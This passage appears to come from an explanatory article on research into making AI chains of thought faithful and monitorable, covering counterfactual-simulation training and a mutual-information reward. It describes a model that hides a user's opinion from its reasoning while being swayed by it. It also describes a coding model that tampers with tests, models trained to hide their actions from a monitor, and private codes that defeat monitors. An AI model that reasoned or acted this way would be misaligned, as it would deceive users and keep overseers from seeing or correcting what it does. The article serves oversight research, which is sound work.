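For questions with hints, Hase and Potts score the simulator using the square root of Guan and colleagues' measure. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, and its scores rose by 31 to 48 percentage points. Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in the logic set where the hint changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

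In one ethics question, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which their husband had been saving for breakfast. The prompt includes the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, reasoned that eating the doughnut was rude but minor, and answered that it wasn't wrong. Its reasoning didn't disclose that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, the model explained why most people would call eating the doughnut wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response "to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer.

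Asking for faithful reasoning worked much less well than training for it. Hase and Potts prompted Qwen3-235B with a definition of faithfulness, a request for an exhaustive account and a description of the test, but training beat the best of these prompts by 25 points. They also made gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, which barely changed its score. Longer reasoning may therefore help on average, as Guan and colleagues found, but do little about a particular kind of omission.

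They also compared the rewriting method with reinforcement learning alone, using the same test of faithfulness:

| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a score of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| Score on new kinds of hint | 81% | About 67% |
| Average length after training (137 words before) | 133 words | 187 words |

The last row suggests that informative reasoning can be short. Reinforcement learning made the text longer, probably because longer chains of thought happened to be more faithful at the start. The rewritten versions were as short as the originals but included the sentence that mattered.

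Accuracy usually fell by only 1 to 2 points. Hase and Potts didn't reward correct answers in this training, and they suspect that doing so would prevent most of the drop. They didn't test this, so it isn't clear how the two rewards would interact over a long training run.

The gains were much smaller for more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different mineral. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, a simulator that saw only the answers also improved, so the gain there came from more consistent answers and not from better reasoning. There was no gain on a broad test of knowledge.

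The method also largely failed with hints against an answer. One such hint was a comment in the prompt that marked an option as incorrect, with an instruction not to show it to the model. Training raised the score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hase and Potts note that language models have often handled negation badly.

This failure suggests that the model learns to report certain kinds of influence without learning to report influences in general. It did well on hints it hadn't seen in training, but those hints, like the ones in training, favoured an answer. Training on hints didn't transfer to general changes, or vice versa. A developer would need to include many kinds of influence in training, and could still miss an important one.

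Larger models benefited more from the training. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both scored 35% on new kinds of hint before training, and 61% and 70% respectively afterwards. If this pattern continues, it would partly offset the decline that OpenAI and AISI have measured, but three sizes of one model family are too few to tell whether it will.

Hase and Potts describe the result as better faithfulness, but they showed only that the text became a better guide to what the model would do. The doughnut reasoning lets a reader predict what the model would have answered without the user's opinion, but the model might have reached its answer before writing any of it. The prediction may still be enough for an overseer who wants to know whether the opinion made a difference.

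### Measuring how much the text gives away

Hase and Potts need a second version of every question and a model to make the predictions. Another approach, from Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues, rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output on the original question. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

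mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the chain of thought

Suppose a coding model tampers with the tests in half of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. Before reading anything, an overseer has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model tampered in a given attempt, as with a coin toss.

If the model writes "fix the program" every time, the overseer learns nothing, and the mutual information is 0. If it always states which of the two actions it is about to take, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it mentions the test file in 80% of the attempts where it tampers and in 20% of the honest ones, the overseer can guess correctly 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

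*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can't learn anything from a chain of thought unless the mutual information between the chain of thought and the model's output is above zero. A positive value isn't enough, though, and the paper describes two ways a monitor can fall short even when the information is there.

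In the first, called the information gap, the monitor can't extract the information the text contains. If the model wrote "blue" before tampering and "green" before working honestly, the mutual information would be a full bit, but a monitor that didn't know the code would learn nothing. In the second, called elicitation error, the monitor can read the text but doesn't draw the best conclusion from it. For example, it might understand a plan to return whatever value the test expects but not recognise it as cheating.

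Anwar and colleagues proposed two training methods in that paper. One rewards a model for reasoning that helps a monitor reach the right verdict, which requires someone to know that verdict. The other rewards mutual information and needs no labels.

In December 2026, Bakker and Anwar reported on the second method as an extra stage at the end of training. Because it doesn't use a monitor, it can't teach the model to exploit a particular monitor's weaknesses. They first tried it on models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, in three ways:

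- training the model to compress its chain of thought
- training it against a monitor, so that it learned to hide what it was doing
- fine-tuning it on made-up documents

Monitorability improved in all three cases. The second result is probably the most useful for developers who discover that a grader has been reading the chain of thought, because it suggests that they can repair some of the damage.

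They also tried the method on models with undamaged reasoning. Both monitors and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) became better at predicting unsafe responses. The chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer and more consistent with it. Greater consistency is desirable given Yan and Hewitt's experiments, in which models reasoned about staying within a word limit and then wrote far more.

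Reasoning can be consistent with the output without revealing every influence on it, though. In the earlier example, the model answers B because a professor favours B. If its reasoning is a tidy argument for B that leaves out the professor, a reader can still predict the answer perfectly, so the reasoning scores as fully informative about the output. The same reasoning would be judged unfaithful under counterfactual simulation, because a reader would wrongly expect the model to answer B without the professor's hint.

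The mutual-information reward suits an overseer who wants to know what a model is about to do, while Hase and Potts's method suits one who wants to know why. The mutual-information reward also needs much less preparation, because it works with any prompt. A developer could use both, but would still need to check for private codes like "blue" and "green", which count as informative under the mutual-information reward. One check is to give the reasoning to people or to a weaker monitor that played no part in the training, and see if they can predict the output too.
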